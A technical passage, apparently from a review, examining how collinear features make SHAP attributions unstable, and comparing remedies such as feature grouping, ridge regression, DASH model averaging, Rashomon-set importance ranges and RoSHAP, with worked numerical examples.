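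|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.99 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 |
| (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 4 | 2.01 |

The model (3, −1) makes almost the same predictions as the others, but mistakenly taking absolute values before summing the SHAP values doubles the group's importance. With 400 cases, least squares almost never produces coefficients this far apart at a correlation of 0.99. At 0.999, the coefficients differ by at least 4 in about 7% of samples.

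*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gives one member of a correlated pair a positive value and the other a negative one. In that case, it matters whether absolute values are taken before or after the pair's values are combined. *GRASP* (2026), a method that uses SHAP values to decide which groups of patient features a model should keep, takes absolute values first and then averages them within each group. This gives the group a score of 1 for the model (1, 1) and 2 for (3, −1). Averaging also means that adding a useless column lowers the group's score.

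In their study of Mexican adults, Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues added the signed SHAP values of age and sex for each person. Age had an importance of 0.301 and sex 0.186, but their combined importance was only 0.317 because they often push a person's risk in opposite directions. Age and sex are not redundant, so the cancellation hides two real effects. Signed sums suit groups of redundant features, but a group of unrelated features also needs a separate bar for each feature.

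### Who decides the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by their practical meaning or by their statistical dependence. They say there is "no gold standard" and that several groupings of the same features may be informative. Only grouping by dependence targets collinearity. In their example, a random forest predicts car-insurance claims from 23 features, grouped by meaning into personal information, driving record and the car. Income is in one group and the value of the car in another. If the two are correlated, as seems likely, retraining the forest can still shift attribution between their groups.

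Leaving one redundant feature out of a group undoes most of the benefit of grouping. Suppose three features each have a true coefficient of 1, their pairwise correlations are 0.99, and there are 400 training cases. The sum of all three estimated coefficients has a standard error of 0.05, but the sum of any two has a standard error of 0.41 because credit can shift between those two and the third.

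Aas and colleagues cluster features by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, and add up the Shapley values in each cluster. One of their reasons is that a set of correlated features can matter a lot even if none of them appears in a top-ten list. They leave the dependence measure, the clustering method and the size of the clusters to the analyst. These choices interact, since for normally distributed features a cutoff of 0.7 on Kendall's tau is about as strict as 0.89 on the ordinary correlation.

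A correlation cutoff also doesn't define groups by itself. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.28, and clustering methods differ on whether to group all three. Pairwise cutoffs would also miss the ten household budget shares from the first section, because the correlations between them are all weak.

The SHAP library's bar-plot notebook recommends a measure of redundancy that uses the target. It trains an XGBoost model on every pair of features, which takes 435 models for 30 features, to measure how well one feature can replace the other. The resulting distance runs from 0 for fully redundant to 1 for independent. By default the plot joins features whose distance is below 0.5, and the analyst can raise this cutoff to 0.9. This measure captures the kind of redundancy that matters for attributions, but the groups depend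 on the training sample and can change with new data.

Analysts can also write the hierarchy by hand. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* includes two for the same eight housing features. One groups average occupancy with the characteristics of the house, and the other groups it with income and population. Both are reasonable, but they can give different values in a model with interactions. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), working mainly on images, likewise find in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that the usefulness of Owen values "critically depends on how feature groups are defined". Fixing the groups before training at least keeps the results from influencing the choice.

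Even a well-chosen group gives a less detailed explanation than separate attributions would. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could name income and debt-to-income ratio jointly as the main reasons for refusing a loan. That explanation would still hold after the model was retrained, but the applicant would not learn from it whether paying off debt would help.

### Removing a redundant feature

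If x₂ is dropped from the two-feature example, the best model is 1.99x₁, and the error rises from 1.00 to 1.02. With 400 cases, the remaining coefficient has a standard error of 0.05, so the explanation hardly changes from one sample to the next. With fewer than about 50 training cases, dropping the feature would improve the expected accuracy, because estimating a second coefficient would add more than 0.02 to the error.

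The error added by removing one of two correlated features rises quickly as their correlation falls. If both have a true coefficient of 1, the added error is 1 − ρ², which is 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99 but 0.44 at 0.75. A cutoff of 0.75 is not unusual. *Is collinearity harmul?*, from the feature-selection package ARFS, applies it to the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, with three artificial columns added to the 30 measurements. The filter reduced the 33 features to 15, and the importances varied less afterwards.

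The filter keeps a random member of each collinear set without using the target, so which features survived was a matter of chance. With all 33 features, worst perimeter and worst concave points ranked highest by SHAP. The filter removed both, along with all other radius and perimeter measurements, and mean area then ranked first. A reader of the second ranking could wrongly conclude that perimeter has nothing to do with malignancy.

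Using SHAP rank to decide which correlated feature to keep brings the instability back. The credit-scoring study takes the 25 top-ranked features and drops the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair, but it never drops a feature from the top ten, because doing so often made the model less accurate. Which features are kept outside the top ten therefore depends on one model's ranking, and correlated pairs within the top ten can still swap ranks.

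A feature can add little to a model and still carry a lot of information. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.734 with age and sex alone, and adding seven body measurements raised it by only 0.016. Without age and sex, the seven measurements reached 0.701. An explanation of a reduced model should therefore list each dropped feature next to the retained feature that represents it.

Replacing both features with their average is often safer than choosing between them. In the example, averaging loses no accuracy because the true coefficients are equal. If only x₁ affected the target, averaging would add a quarter as much error as dropping x₁ by mistake. The average of standardised radius and perimeter is a sensible measure of tumour size, but an average of less closely related features may be hard to interpret.

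### Ridge regression

Ridge regression keeps every feature and penalises large coefficients. It minimises

sum of squared errors + λ(w₁² + w₂²),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. For a fixed sum of coefficients, the penalty is smallest when they are equal, so ridge has the preference for sharing that the lasso lacks. With n cases and features scaled to variance 1, ridge multiplies the least-squares estimates by

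n(1 + ρ) / (n(1 + ρ) + λ) for the sum of the coefficients,

n(1 − ρ) / (n(1 − ρ) + λ) for their difference.

With 400 cases, two features correlated at 0.99 and λ = 40, ridge regression multiplies the sum of the two coefficients by 796/836 (95%) and their difference by 4/44 (9%). The difference shrinks far more because the squared error curves about 200 times less in that direction. Least-squares coefficients of (1.5, 0.5) become (1.00, 0.91), so the importance ratio falls from 3:1 to 1.1:1.

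The penalty that predicts best is weaker than the one that best stabilises SHAP values. In this example, a λ of about 6 minimises the expected extra test error, at 0.003, but leaves 40% of the difference. At λ = 40 the extra error is 0.011, against 0.005 for least squares. An analyst who tunes the penalty only for accuracy will therefore get less stable SHAP values than a stronger penalty would give with a negligible loss of accuracy.

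Ridge multiplies the difference between the two features' coefficients by a positive number, so the features keep the order they had under least squares and the flip rate is the same. As with conditional SHAP, the bars become nearly equal but can still swap.

Near-equal SHAP bars can also be wrong. If only x₁ affects the target, with a coefficient of 2, least squares gives coefficients of (2, 0) on average. The difference between them is 2.8 standard errors from zero, so 400 cases are usually enough to show that x₁ matters more. Ridge with λ = 40 hides this difference because its penalty splits the effect almost evenly, giving about (1.04, 0.86).

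The split also depends on units. For perfectly round tumours measured in millimetres, perimeter is 2π times radius, so it needs a smaller coefficient for the same effect. Ridge would give perimeter 97.5% of the credit unless the analyst standardised the features first.

### The one-standard-error rule

Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues chose the penalty separately for the logistic regression they explained. They used the strongest penalty that kept cross-validated error within one standard error of the lowest, reasoning that the weakly penalised model with the lowest error tends to give correlated features large coefficients that offset each other. The stronger penalty barely lowered the AUC.

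In the two-feature example, the standard error of a mean squared error measured on 400 cases is about 0.07. The rule would allow a penalty of about 120, which shrinks the difference between the coefficients to 3% of its unpenalized value and their sum to 87%. The rule therefore allows quite heavy penalties on small datasets, and these also shrink the SHAP values of useful, uncorrelated features.

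The rankings of the study's leading features were fairly stable. Across 1,000 resampled datasets, the 95% interval ran from 2nd to 7th place for sex and from 2nd to 6th for height. Eight features, including pulse pressure and diastolic pressure, had intervals that spanned ten or more places. The rankings also agreed closely across 50 cross-validation models (0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1), but those models shared most of their training rows.

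For this reason the researchers also reported importance by domain, such as blood pressure or body measurements. These totals do not depend on how SHAP divides credit within a domain. However, the product of body mass index and age, which ranked fifth of the 20 features, is in a separate domain for interactions. Credit can still move between that domain and the two that contain body mass index and age.

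The rule chooses a model for its explanation. If the weakly penalised version makes the predictions, its own SHAP values may be quite different, and anyone debugging it needs those values. Ridge also has no direct equivalent for boosted trees. XGBoost's squared penalty applies to the trees' leaf values, regardless of which feature a tree split on, so it doesn't spread splits across duplicate features.

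### Corrections to SHAP's output

Other methods adjust a model's SHAP values or rankings without changing the model. Salih (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, searched three databases and found only seven papers on explanation methods that deal with collinearity, four of them specific to SHAP.

One of the four is by Basu and Maji (2020), in *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*. When their algorithm computes the value of feature xⱼ, it adds to each known feature xₖ the adjustment

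−[ cov(xⱼ, xₖ) / var(xⱼ) ] × xⱼ,

which removes the linear dependence of xₖ on xⱼ. The method applies only to numeric features and assumes that their relationships are linear.

Basu and Maji tested the correction on house prices by adding a near-copy of one feature. For one house, adding the copy changed the original feature's SHAP value in a random forest from −211 to −108, and the correction restored it to −214. But the copy also received −210, so together the two had about twice the original credit. Basu and Maji acknowledge that corrected values are not additive and must be recomputed for each combination of features. The corrected values therefore no longer decompose the prediction, as SHAP values are meant to do.

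The published formula does not explain the restored value either. The algorithm adds the same adjustment whether xⱼ keeps its own value or gets a random one. In a linear model, or any model that adds up separate effects of the two features, the adjustments cancel and leave the ordinary SHAP value. Basu and Maji avoided linear models because the coefficients are unstable. Their tests covered individual houses but not changes between retrained models.

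Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, correct the ranking instead. They train a model, rank its features by SHAP, remove the top one and retrain, repeating until two features are left. In each round, they divide each feature's position by the number of features still in the model. They sum these fractions to get the feature's score, and features with lower scores rank higher. Removing one of two redundant features should make the other rise in the next round.

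They applied this to nine heart measurements from 2,000 people, using five kinds of model to predict sex. All five had an accuracy of about 0.84, but their SHAP rankings differed. After the correction, all five agreed on the first, second and last features. The corrected ranking also matched known differences between men and women better than the SHAP ranking did, with a rank correlation of 0.61 against 0.38. However, nine features are too few to make that improvement convincing.

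The correction cannot change which feature ranks first. With nine features, the one removed in the first round scores 1/9, and every other feature scores at least 2/9. If chance put radius ahead of perimeter in the original model, radius stays ahead. The method can usefully show that perimeter would have done nearly as well, but the order of the two remains arbitrary.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Dependent Features* (Salih, 2024) later proposed a method that does not use the trained model. The method calculates a feature's effect by multiplying the slope from a regression of the target on that feature by the sum of the slopes from regressions of the features on one another. If the features were all uncorrelated, that sum would be zero, and so would every feature's effect. The slopes also depend on units. For wine quality, density ranked first and total sulphur dioxide last, probably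 because density barely varies in its usual units while sulphur dioxide varies by tens of milligrams per litre.

Salih judged this method more robust than SHAP because its rankings changed less when the top feature was removed, scoring 0.201 against 0.337 on the wine data, where 0 means no change. But a regression on one feature gives the same slope whatever other features are in the dataset, so the rankings should change little. A low score doesn't show that a ranking is informative, since listing the features alphabetically would score 0.

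## Explaining many models at once

Grouping, feature removal and ridge regression all end with one model to explain. An analyst can instead collect many models that predict about equally well and explain them together. Some methods average the explanations into one ranking, and others report how much the models differ.

### How DASH averages explanations

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) comes from Caraker and colleagues' paper on first-mover bias, the idea that boosting favours whichever correlated feature it uses first. DASH trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree sees only 10% to 50% of the features, so different models tend to rely on different features from a correlated group. DASH then drops every model whose validation score is too far from the best. In the simulations, the cutoff was an error within 0.08 of the lowest, and about 46 models met it at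 a correlation of 0.9.

DASH next picks a varied subset of the remaining models. Each model's profile is how much the splits on each feature reduced the error. Starting from the most accurate model, DASH repeatedly adds the model whose profile differs most from its closest match among those already chosen. It stops at 30 models, or earlier if every remaining candidate closely resembles a chosen one. In the simulations it usually stopped at about 12. DASH then computes marginal SHAP values for each chosen model with 100 background rows and averages them across models for each case and feature. Finally, it scores how much the models disagree.

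In the simulations described earlier, at a correlation of 0.9, DASH had a stability of 0.977, compared with 0.958 for the tuned model. Averaging over seeds was about as stable as DASH. Averaging 30 models chosen at random from those that passed the accuracy filter gave 0.976, so the diversity step added almost nothing to stability, though it divided credit slightly more evenly within groups.

These scores barely change when features are reordered within groups, so the overlap between top-five lists is more informative. It was 0.546 for the tuned model, 0.863 for DASH and 0.922 for averaging over seeds. DASH did better than seed averaging when the target included squares, products and a sine curve, with stability of 0.887 compared with 0.857 at a correlation of 0.9. The tuned model's stability was 0.811.

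On real data, Caraker and colleagues kept the rows fixed and repeated the training 50 times.

| Dataset | Features | Best of 30 tuned models | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 81 | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 8 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The rise from 0.376 to 0.925 is probably due largely to a weak baseline. In each repetition, the single model was the best of 30 candidates with very different settings, so its settings changed along with its seed. Picking the best of 200 candidates made the ranking even less stable (0.339). By contrast, the 50 breast-cancer models in *The Attribution Impossibility* shared their settings and disagreed on only 8% of feature pairs, which usually corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.95. By this measure, keeping the settings fixed may be enough to make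 a ranking as stable as DASH's.

### What averaging cannot remove

Caraker and colleagues ran an experiment that crossed datasets with model seeds. The seed accounted for 41% of the variation in the tuned model's importances and the dataset for 38%. With DASH, the seed accounted for 16% and the dataset for 74%. DASH's averaging reduced the total variation by about two thirds, removing 86% of the variation due to the seed but only 31% of the variation due to the dataset.

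Some variation remains after averaging because all the models learn from the same rows. In the running two-feature example, if least squares happens to give coefficients of (1.35, 0.65) in one sample, models fitted to resamples of it scatter around those values, so their average is equally lopsided.

This may explain a result in *The Attribution Impossibility*. At a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that the ranking of two features in the same group flipped in 18.7% of comparisons between single models, and in 3.7% after averaging 25 models. But if two features have the same expected importance, averaging should not bring their flip rate below 50%. So if the features in each group did have equal effects, the training rows must already have favoured some of them by chance, and averaging made that ranking reproducible.

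Averaging also shifts importance to the irrelevant feature when only one of two correlated features matters. In the simulation where the tuned model gave the irrelevant feature 6.8% of the importance, seed averaging gave it 7.4% and DASH gave it 8.9%. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

### Which model the average describes

Because SHAP values are additive, averaging them over several models gives the SHAP values of a model that averages their predictions, as long as all the models use the same background data. These averages are not the SHAP values of the deployed model. Suppose both the deployed model and the averaged model have a base value of 1.0, but the deployed model gives an applicant a score of 2.4 and the averaged model gives 2.1. The averaged SHAP values add up to 1.1, so they leave 0.3 of the applicant's actual score unexplained.

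Caraker and colleagues propose DASH as an offline audit that leaves the deployed model unchanged, and suggest that banks record both rankings. If an organisation deployed the averaged model instead, the explanation would be exact. In the simulations, averaging over seeds gave better predictions than the tuned model, but each prediction would mean running about 30 models.

Caraker and colleagues cite Paillard and colleagues as recommending SHAP values for a single large ensemble. Averaging signed SHAP values across models already amounts to explaining one ensemble, which reduces the disagreement between them. The "ensemble" baseline that performed poorly in the experiments was a single sequence of 2,000 boosted trees, not an average of separately trained models.

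The two papers by Caraker and colleagues use the name DASH for different calculations. The first-mover paper averages each case's signed SHAP values across models, then takes absolute values. *The Attribution Impossibility* averages the models' global importances, which are already absolute. Suppose one model has coefficients of 3 and −1 on a correlated pair, another has −1 and 3, and both have 1.5 on an independent third feature. The first method gives each feature in the pair an importance of 1 and ranks the third feature first, while the second gives each of them 2 and ranks the third feature last.

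Noise also never cancels in the absolute version. A useless feature with a coefficient of 0.3 in half the models and −0.3 in the rest has an average importance of 0.3 instead of 0. The stability results above come from the signed version, while the theory of how many models to train is about the absolute one.

### How many models to train

Let Δ be the importance gap between two features and σ its spread from model to model. Averaged over M independent models, the gap has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so the average puts the features in the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ). Keeping that probability below δ requires

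M ≥ (σ/Δ)² × [Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)]²,

which is 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² for δ = 5%. An analyst therefore needs 3 models if the gap equals the spread, 11 if it is half the spread, and about 120 if it is 0.15 of the spread. Even then, two teams that each average their own models would disagree about the order 9.5% of the time. If the gap is zero, no number of models is enough, and a tie is the only sensible report.

Caraker and colleagues recommend using at least 25 models, which they say brings the flip rate below 1%. It did not do so for the least stable pair of features in the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area.

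| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0.0% |

Caraker and colleagues put this pair's gap at about 0.15 of its spread. The formula then gives a 14% chance of the wrong order even with 50 models, yet they observed no flips. This may be because they drew the averages from a pool of only 50 trained models. If they drew without replacement, every average of 50 contained the same models, so the order could not flip. The number of models needed could also be far above 120, because the 48% flip rate they report elsewhere for this pair implies a gap of about 0.05 of the spread, which would take more than 1,000 models.

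They suggest estimating Δ and σ from a pilot run of five models, but the standard error of the estimated Δ/σ would then be at least 0.45. A pair with a true ratio of 0.15 could easily appear to have a ratio of 0.6, and the formula would then give a sample size of only 8 models.

An adaptive version starts with five models and trains more, up to 25, only for pairs that remain in doubt. Caraker and colleagues expect it to need about 12 models on average. However, it can stop early based on a screen that compares how often one model's trees split on each feature. On the breast-cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs the screen flagged were unstable, but the screen found only 27% of all the unstable pairs.

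The paper also claims that no unbiased method has lower variance than averaging, because the variance of the average equals a theoretical minimum, the Cramér–Rao bound. The proof assumes that each model provides 1/σ² of information about the true mean. That is correct for a normal distribution, but other smooth distributions with the same variance provide more. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median of many models has half the variance of their mean. It is still true that no estimate that is unbiased for every distribution has lower variance than the plain average. The normal assumption also looks reasonable for the breast-cancer data, where a test found no clear departure from it for 412 of the 435 pairs.

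### Scoring disagreement between models

DASH's last stage computes a Feature Stability Index for each feature. The index is the standard deviation of the feature's SHAP value across models, averaged over cases and divided by the feature's importance. Caraker and colleagues plot the index against importance and interpret features above the median on both as members of correlated groups.

Their own validation casts doubt on this reading. In the simulated data, the index had a rank correlation between −0.991 and −0.995 with true importance at every level of collinearity, including zero. The index therefore ranks features in nearly the reverse order of importance, so hardly any feature can be above the median on both. At a correlation of 0.95, where every feature belongs to a correlated group, the plot would flag almost none of them.

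On the breast-cancer data, the plot placed worst perimeter and worst area among the "robust drivers", the category for features with trustworthy rankings, even though these two features swap places most often. Each may well be reliably important, but an index that scores features one at a time cannot show whether their order is reliable. The flip rate of each pair measures this directly.

### Ranges of importance

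Reporting the range of a feature's importance across good models avoids choosing a representative model. Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature, and they call the range of this measure across the Rashomon set model class reliance. In the running example with a margin of 0.02, the range is about 1.0 to 8.8 for either feature alone, but 8.3 to 9.4 when both are shuffled together. So a good model can do without x₁ or x₂, but not both.

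Fisher and colleagues used such ranges to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they examined flexible models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. They assumed that at least one of these well-performing models relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

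Model class reliance does not show which values within the range are typical. Computing it also requires finding the lowest and highest values over a whole class of models. Fisher and colleagues describe procedures for doing this with linear and kernel models but leave neural networks as an open problem.

*Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2022) introduced ShapleyVIC, which gives each feature an average importance across many models and a 95% interval for its importance in a new near-optimal model. It measures importance with SAGE values, which are Shapley values whose payoff is the reduction in a model's error instead of its prediction. Ning and colleagues fitted one logistic regression, drew random coefficients around it, and kept 350 near-optimal sets, meaning those whose loss was within 5% of the lowest. They then pooled the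 350 models as if each were a separate study in a meta-analysis.

One test used 21 features from the records of 20,000 intensive-care patients to predict death within 24 hours. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, ranked 14th by SHAP in the best model and 13th on average across all 350. But its importance varied widely, and it ranked in the top seven in 19 of the models. Someone who saw only the best model's SHAP ranking would not know that some equally usable models depend heavily on creatinine.

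In the other test, on reoffending data, race ranked second by SHAP in the best model, but its average ShapleyVIC value was slightly below zero. All the variance inflation factors were below 1.1, so collinearity was not the reason. The comparison also changed the importance measure as well as the number of models. SHAP importance measures how far a feature moves the predictions, while SAGE, which ShapleyVIC uses, measures how much the feature reduces the error, so some of the difference may not come from using many models.

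For features with a variance inflation factor above 2, Ning and colleagues replace SAGE values with their absolute values, because they suspect that large negative values are artefacts of correlation. This rule applied to 11 of the 21 intensive-care features. It can inflate importance, because positive and negative values no longer cancel. The averages and intervals also depend on how they drew the coefficients, since a wider spread of draws includes more unusual models. One correlated feature can have high importance in models where the other has low importance, but separate intervals for the two features do not show this.

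### A distribution that allows for new data

The Rashomon set depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 cases 500 times, and the number of good decision trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the good trees' reliance on a feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no reliance, so the feature looked dispensable. The same feature looked essential in another resample, where reliance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36.

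Their method finds the Rashomon set of each resample, computes the feature's importance in every model in it, and averages the results. For feature j and any importance level k,

RID_j(k) = the average, over resamples, of the share of good models in which the importance of j is at most k.

The output is a full distribution of a variable's importance, which gives an analyst the average, an interval or the chance that the importance exceeds some level. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents it as a response to two separate problems, the variety of good models for one dataset and the shifts in estimates when even a single observation changes. The importance measure can be SHAP, permutation importance or almost any other bounded measure.

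Suppose radius and perimeter are interchangeable and the good models are two trees, one that splits only on radius and one that splits only on perimeter. Each feature then has full importance in one tree and zero in the other. This distribution represents the uncertainty fairly, but its average, half of full importance, describes neither tree. Adding diameter as a third interchangeable column, and with it a third tree, means each feature has zero importance in two of the three trees. The distribution therefore depends on how many redundant columns the dataset contains, as conditional SHAP values do.

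Donnelly and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the importance in the process that generated the data. The proof assumes that models close to the true process in error are also close to it in importance. Collinearity undermines this assumption. If only radius affects the outcome and perimeter is an exact duplicate, the two trees have identical errors but opposite importances. With duplicates, the distribution can describe importance across the good models, but it cannot recover importance in the process that generated the data. The method also needs a complete list of good models for each resample. When the paper appeared, small decision trees were the only nonlinear models for which this was practical.

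### Rankings with gaps

Laberge and colleagues report only the comparisons on which every good model agrees. They place feature j above feature k if j is at least as important as k in every model in the Rashomon set, and leave the pair unordered if the models disagree. This gives a partial order, which they compute for single predictions and for whole datasets.

If we add two independent features with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.1 to the running example, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ can each range from 0.29 to 1.71 among the good models, those whose error is within 1% of the lowest. The coefficient of the third feature ranges from 1.4 to 1.6, and that of the fourth from 0 to 0.2. The partial order therefore places x₁, x₂ and the third feature above the fourth, but leaves the top three unordered because their order varies between good models. Treating x₁ and x₂ as one group adds a comparison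 that is missing for the individual features, because the group ranks above the third feature in every good model.

One good model that reverses a comparison is enough to remove it from the partial order, so the order depends heavily on the margin used to define a good model. At 1.6%, at least one good model ranks x₁ below the fourth feature, even though x₁'s true coefficient is ten times as large. As the margin shrinks to zero, the order becomes the complete ranking of the single best model. No statistical rule determines the right margin, so a published partial order should include the margin used.

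Laberge and colleagues prove that any comparison in their partial order also holds in the rankings that existing approaches produce. For example, averaging importance over models in the Rashomon set cannot contradict a comparison on which all the models agree. Laberge and colleagues apply the method to additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, for which they can characterise the set of good models.

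### Penalising instability in the score

*RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single ranking but lowers the score of features whose importance varies. Its motivating example is a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. Classification was perfect on three different train-test splits, but the three top-ranked genes differed each time.

RoSHAP refits the model on many resamples of the data and records each feature's total absolute SHAP value in each run. The score is

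(1 − P₀) × m² / s,

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's importance is zero, m is the median of the non-zero values, and s is the standard deviation over all runs. In a simulation with 600 cases, ten useful features and 990 useless ones, both 10 runs and 1,000 runs put eight of the useful features in the top 12. A single SHAP ranking put four in the top ten and gave no importance at all to the strongest.

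The useful features in that simulation were independent apart from their shared link to the outcome, so it does not test collinearity. The formula suggests that redundant features would score poorly. Suppose a feature has an importance of 2 in every run, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its score is 4/0.1 = 40. Now suppose the data also contain a duplicate of that feature, and each run uses one of the two at random. Each then has an importance of 2 in half the runs and 0 in the others, so its standard deviation is 1 and its score is 0.5 × 4/1 = 2. An independent feature with an importance of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 10 and ranks above both. A laboratory that chose genes by this score could discard the strongest signal in its data if two genes carried that signal.

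Xiang and colleagues resample the data but leave randomness in training to future work. Averaging over seeds instead varies the training and keeps the data fixed.

### Costs and trade-offs

On the simulated data, Caraker and colleagues report that tuning and explaining a single model took 44 seconds, DASH took 140, and averaging over seeds took 234. DASH trains more models than averaging over seeds does, but explains fewer. However, choosing the best of 200 models and explaining only that one took 249 seconds, longer than DASH, which also trained 200 models and explained about 12. These timings are hard to reconcile, so the ranking by running time may not hold for other implementations.

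| Method | Models required | Output | Main drawback with correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over seeds | About 25 to 30 trained and explained | One ranking | Keeps the training sample's accidental preference |
| DASH | 200 trained, about 12 explained | One ranking and instability scores | Same, and can credit irrelevant features more |
| Model class reliance | No retraining, but a search for each feature's extremes | Lowest and highest reliance | Shows no typical value |
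| ShapleyVIC | One trained, about 350 sampled | Average and interval | Depends on the sampling rule |
| Rashomon Importance Distribution | Every good model for every resample | Full distribution | Depends on the number of duplicates |
| Partial order | The whole Rashomon set, often from a formula | Comparisons that all good models share | May leave the main features unordered |
| RoSHAP | 10 to 1,000 trained and explained | One ranking | Penalises signals that several features share |

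Training 25 boosted-tree models on tabular data is often practical, and an analyst who averages their feature importances can use the same values to calculate the flip rate of every pair of features. Averaging over seeds has no effect, however, if training involves no random choices, as with XGBoost's default settings. Resampling the rows avoids that problem and shows how much the ranking depends on which rows are in the training data.

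All of these methods need the training data or something close to it. A regulator or rejected loan applicant with only the deployed model and some background data can compute the model's SHAP values, but cannot find out whether the attributions would differ for another equally accurate model.

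## What this means for published findings and official explanations

Readers of a published SHAP ranking usually see only one model's explanation. Authors often call their results reproducible, but the word can mean three things. Rerunning means executing the same code on the same data with the same seed. Retraining means fitting the model again to the same data with a new seed, new settings or resampled rows. Repeating means doing the study again with newly collected data.

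Collinearity has little effect on whether an analysis gives the same SHAP attributions when it is rerun with everything fixed. The software makes the same arbitrary choice between correlated features such as radius and perimeter every time, apart from rounding and any random sampling in the SHAP estimator. Attributions can change when the model is retrained with different random choices or different rows. They can also change when the study is repeated on new data, because noise in the new data can decide which of two redundant features fits slightly better.

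A fixed seed is little evidence that an explanation is stable. Lee (2026), in *Explainable machine learning framework with Granger-based temporal predictive validation*, gave every algorithm the seed 19 to ensure "full reproducibility", but this only ensures that a rerun returns the same numbers. Trying several seeds can also fail to reveal instability. In *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* (2026), XGBoost produced identical rankings for every seed because it sampled neither rows nor columns, but its rankings were inconsistent when the researchers perturbed the analysis.

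SHAP rankings that agree across random seeds may not hold on new data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), rankings from different seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks on elite matches, but the findings transferred only to a limited extent to university teams. The two levels of play differ in many ways, so collinearity may not be the reason.

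Gene rankings can fail to replicate even without a predictive model. *REDE* (2026) ranked genes by how strongly their activity differed between groups of samples, using nine cohorts across three cancers. Even in the best comparison, two cohorts shared fewer than a third of their top 25 genes. The first breast-cancer cohort shared one gene with the validation cohort and none with the external test cohort. The cohorts agreed much more on the direction of the differences than on the rankings. When a SHAP ranking of genes fails to replicate, the cause may therefore already be in the data.

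### Why averaging over orders does not help

Some researchers believe that SHAP removes the problem of multicollinearity. *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* (Treister-Goltzman, 2025) used 33 predictors, including poverty, crime and smoking, to predict the percentage of babies with low birth weight in 35 cities from 2010 to 2022. Treister-Goltzman acknowledges that many of the predictors could be highly correlated, but calls the assessment of their importance "invulnerable" to multicollinearity. The argument is that SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can join the model, and that the contributions add up to the prediction.

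SHAP explains a model that has already been trained. If crime and poverty were exact duplicates and the model used only one of them, marginal SHAP would give that one all the credit for the pair. Averaging over feature orders doesn't change which one the model uses, and additivity fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among features.

In Treister-Goltzman's own results, four models had an R² between 0.79 and 0.82 on the test data, but the influential predictors differed between them. One model, chosen by searching for the most accurate small set of predictors, used only single-parent families, chlamydia infection, violent crime and hazardous air quality. Poverty, racial segregation and prenatal care were among the leading predictors in the other three models, but this model doesn't contain them, so their marginal SHAP values are zero. Only the chlamydia rate was influential in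 all four. The models use different types of algorithm, so collinearity may explain only part of the disagreement.

The data also make it hard to separate the predictors' effects. The 455 observations come from only 35 cities, and keeping each city's years in the same split leaves about 25 cities for training. Some predictors barely change within a city. The percentage of people with diabetes has a standard deviation of 2.64 points across the whole dataset but only 0.33 within Detroit. If all 33 predictors were constant within each city, they would be perfectly collinear across 25 cities, so only changes from year to year make it possible to distinguish their effects.

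Treister-Goltzman is right that multicollinearity need not harm the predictions, which were the study's main aim. But the article also suggests that cities screen for chlamydia, reduce segregation and support single-parent families. Chlamydia could be a cause of low birth weight, or its rate could be a proxy for deprivation that improved several algorithms' predictions. SHAP cannot distinguish these cases, and screening would help much less in the second.

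### Reading a ranking by cluster

Lee's more careful study uses 60 national statistics, such as price indices and interest rates, to predict monthly health-insurance spending in South Korea. Of the 1,770 pairs of indicators, 277 had a correlation of at least 0.90 in absolute value, and the highest was 0.9999. All 60 variance inflation factors were above 5. The largest was about 10.9 million, so a linear model's standard error for that indicator's coefficient would be about 3,300 times what it would be if the indicator were uncorrelated with the others.

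Lee therefore treats high SHAP values as signals about clusters of related indicators rather than about single ones. To check the SHAP ranking from a boosted-tree model, Lee compared it with the coefficients of a penalised linear regression and found only limited agreement. The article's tables nevertheless list the top three indicators for each type of spending. For total spending, these are the number of listed companies, the cost-of-living index and an index of services. A total SHAP value for each cluster would have matched Lee's interpretation better.

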